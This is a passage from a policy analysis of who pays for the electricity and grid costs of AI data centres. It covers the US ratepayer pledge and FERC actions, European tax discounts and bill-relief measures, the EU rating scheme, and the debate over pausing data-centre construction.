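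Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* found no binding enforcement, independent audits or penalties in the pledge, and no agreed method for deciding whether a company has paid enough. *Ratepayer protection reality part 1*, from RAP, which advises energy regulators, says the pledge does not directly change state or federal policy but calls it a useful guide for negotiations. Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* welcomes the commitment but doubts it will calm public opposition. In February 2026, 70% of Wisconsin voters thought the costs of new data centres outweighed the benefits.

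In July President Trump extended the pledge to state governors and utilities and promised that household bills would fall. Boak and Daly (2026) wrote in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that it was unclear whether consumers would save anything, since demand was already growing. By late November the pledge had 327 signatories.

The best-documented result so far is a contract in Georgia, under which the data centre company Equinix agreed in August to pay for a substation, two high-voltage lines and all other grid upgrades for a new site. The contract runs for more than 20 years, and Equinix linked it to the pledge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Equinix's Cy McGeady, Who Called Power AI's Binding Constraint, Joins Ratepayer Fights* (2026). One contract cannot show what the other signatories will do, or whether Equinix would have had to pay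 anyway. PJM's July capacity auction showed no surge in new supply, but four months is too short to finance and build a power plant.

Congress has considered turning parts of the pledge into law. In September the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for a bill on sites of 100 MW or more, but Senate Democrats blocked it. Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026) explains that the bill would have required state regulators only to consider charging these customers the full cost of upgrades. The industry's trade group says its members already pay their full costs and objects to rules that single them out. The Senate has since voted 62 to 33 for a broader bill that would have the federal energy regulator, FERC, set financial protections for sites above 20 MW. The House must still approve it, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers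 over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*.

Regulators may act sooner. In June, the US energy regulator FERC ordered six regional grid operators to defend or change their rules for large users. The American law firm Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that all six have proposed new rules, including upfront deposits, contracts to recover the cost of upgrades, and connections for users who accept cuts to their supply. The terms vary by region, and the states still decide what households pay.

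### Discounts for data centres

Some European governments have cut electricity tax for data centres to attract them. Sweden introduced a lower rate in 2017 and ended it in July 2023. Finland's government decided in 2025 to withdraw its lower rate. Both governments had come to doubt that data centres needed the tax cut, because they already had many other reasons to build in the north.

In Britain, by contrast, the government announced electricity discounts in November 2025 for data centres in some of its AI Growth Zones, areas where it wants to speed up construction. The discounts are due to start in 2027 and are worth up to £24 per MWh in Scotland. At the full discount, the 100 MW site in the Irish example would save almost £17 million a year. British co-location providers that agree to efficiency targets can also pay a reduced climate levy on their electricity.

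A discount can be good value for other customers if it costs less than the data centre saves them. For example, a data centre in Scotland saves everyone money when it uses wind power that the system operator would otherwise pay to switch off. But a discount that applies in every hour also rewards consumption on still days, when using more power raises costs.

### Tax cuts, subsidies and price caps

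Once prices have risen, a government can protect households without changing what data centres pay. It can cut electricity taxes, give households money towards their bills or cap the prices suppliers charge.

The EU's roughly 200 million households use about 580 TWh of electricity a year, at 2,900 kWh each. Cutting their electricity tax by one cent per kWh would cost governments €5.8 billion a year, and offsetting a wholesale price rise of €3 per MWh would cost about €1.7 billion. Most governments can afford relief on that scale, but a fuel crisis can make the cost many times higher.

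After gas prices began to soar in 2021, governments in the EU, Britain and Norway set aside €651 billion to protect households and firms from high energy prices, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The sum covered gas and other fuels as well as electricity. Much of the help went to people who could have managed without it, because a tax cut or a cap on the price per kWh gives most to those who use most. These measures also give them less reason to save electricity when supply is short.

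A cap for all customers would also help data centres. In Ireland, where they use 23% of the electricity, they could receive nearly a quarter of the relief, despite having helped to cause the cost. Governments can avoid this by limiting the relief to households, or to a basic amount of electricity per household. Payments to poorer households cost even less, but the state first has to identify them.

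Moody's is concerned that utilities may have to cover part of the cost of bill relief. If a government caps retail prices without compensating suppliers, they lose money on every kWh they buy for more than the cap. If it holds down network charges, grid companies must borrow until the regulator lets them collect the missing revenue. Owners of power plants that are cheap to run face a different risk, because their extra profits in a gas crisis are an obvious source of money for relief.

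Governments did both in the last crisis. From December 2022 to June 2023 the EU limited the revenue that wind, solar, nuclear and lignite plants could keep to €180 per MWh. France made EDF sell another 20 TWh of nuclear power to its competitors at a low regulated price, which cost the company about €8 billion in 2022. Owners who expect such measures to return may demand higher profits before they build new plants, so relief could delay the supply that would bring prices down.

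The fuel crisis of 2026 has brought these tools back. Mondaq's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the European Commission published a catalogue of measures for governments, based on the most effective ones since 2022. The Commission also planned temporary rules to let governments support the sectors most exposed to price spikes, and recommended that suppliers of fixed-price contracts protect themselves against wholesale price swings. If data centre growth leads to intervention, as Moody's expects, governments will have recent experience to draw on.

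### What the EU has proposed

EU action on data centres so far consists mainly of information and encouragement. In June 2026 the Commission published a roadmap on digitalisation and AI in the energy sector, together with its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The Act would speed up data centre construction, but the European Parliament and national governments have yet to agree on it.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Why half-measures won't solve Europe's data-centre energy crisis* criticises the roadmap for relying on voluntary agreements and containing no binding measures to manage demand. In June, data centre operators, grid companies, energy suppliers and public authorities signed a declaration of intent to reach a joint voluntary agreement in the second half of the year, according to Adnkronos' *Ue*. Voluntary agreements can set out good practice but cannot require companies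 to pay for power lines.

The Commission has also been slow with its data centre rating scheme. *Rating scheme data centres* (European Commission, 2026) scheduled it for the second quarter of 2026, but the Commission published the regulation on 21 September. Parliament and national governments then had two months to object. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

The labels will grade the efficiency of sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment. A PUE of 1.15 or less earns an A, and anything above 1.9 earns a G, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings*. A site at 1.9 uses 65% more electricity than one at 1.15 for the same computing. The labels will also show whether a data centre helps bring about new clean power plants and offers flexibility to the grid.

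The labels will let nearby households see how efficiently a data centre cools its servers. They will not show the site's total electricity consumption, which remains confidential, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. The labels also do not limit consumption.

According to Mondaq, the Commission is consulting until 14 December 2026 on minimum performance standards, which could cover energy efficiency and services to the grid, and expects to adopt them in the second quarter of 2027. *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Commission will first review the rating scheme by the end of 2028. Efficiency standards would reduce the electricity needed for a given amount of computing, but companies could still build more data centres. National regulators would continue to decide who pays for the grid.

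### A pause or faster building

Some campaigners consider these measures too weak. Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues want Europe to pause construction of large new data centres, and argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want to build. They say that before more are approved, the Commission should show how much capacity Europe needs, who will benefit from it, how data centres will add renewable power instead of competing for it, and how households will avoid higher costs.

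Their case goes beyond electricity prices. They write that priority grid access for a large data centre in the Netherlands prevented housing and 50 schools and daycare centres from going ahead. In Marseille, they say, data centres have delayed the electrification of the port and its ferries. They also argue that American companies would run much of the new capacity, so building it would deepen the dependence the EU wants to escape.

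Supporters of faster building agree that grid capacity is short but oppose a pause. The IEA notes that Europe's data centre market grew at about half the world average over the past decade and that delays are already sending investors to places with more spare grid capacity. It wants grid companies to connect ready projects first, offer interruptible connections and steer developers towards areas with spare capacity. It also calls for continued investment in transmission. Supporters argue that a pause would deprive Europe of computing capacity it needs for its economy and independence, while the grid would still need most of the same investment for heat pumps, cars and factories.

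ECFR takes a position between the two that would slow some data centres without stopping them. It wants binding efficiency standards sooner and a fast track to the grid for heavy industry that is giving up fossil fuels, so that wealthier technology companies do not crowd it out.

Ireland's experience suggests that a pause on new connections works slowly. Data centres' share of Ireland's electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 23% in 2025, although new connections had largely stopped, because sites that already had contracts kept opening and filling up. A European pause that spared existing contracts would therefore have little effect on bills in its first few years. It could limit costs later, particularly where the grid is full and gas sets the price. In places with spare lines and surplus wind, it would also turn away customers who could help pay for both.
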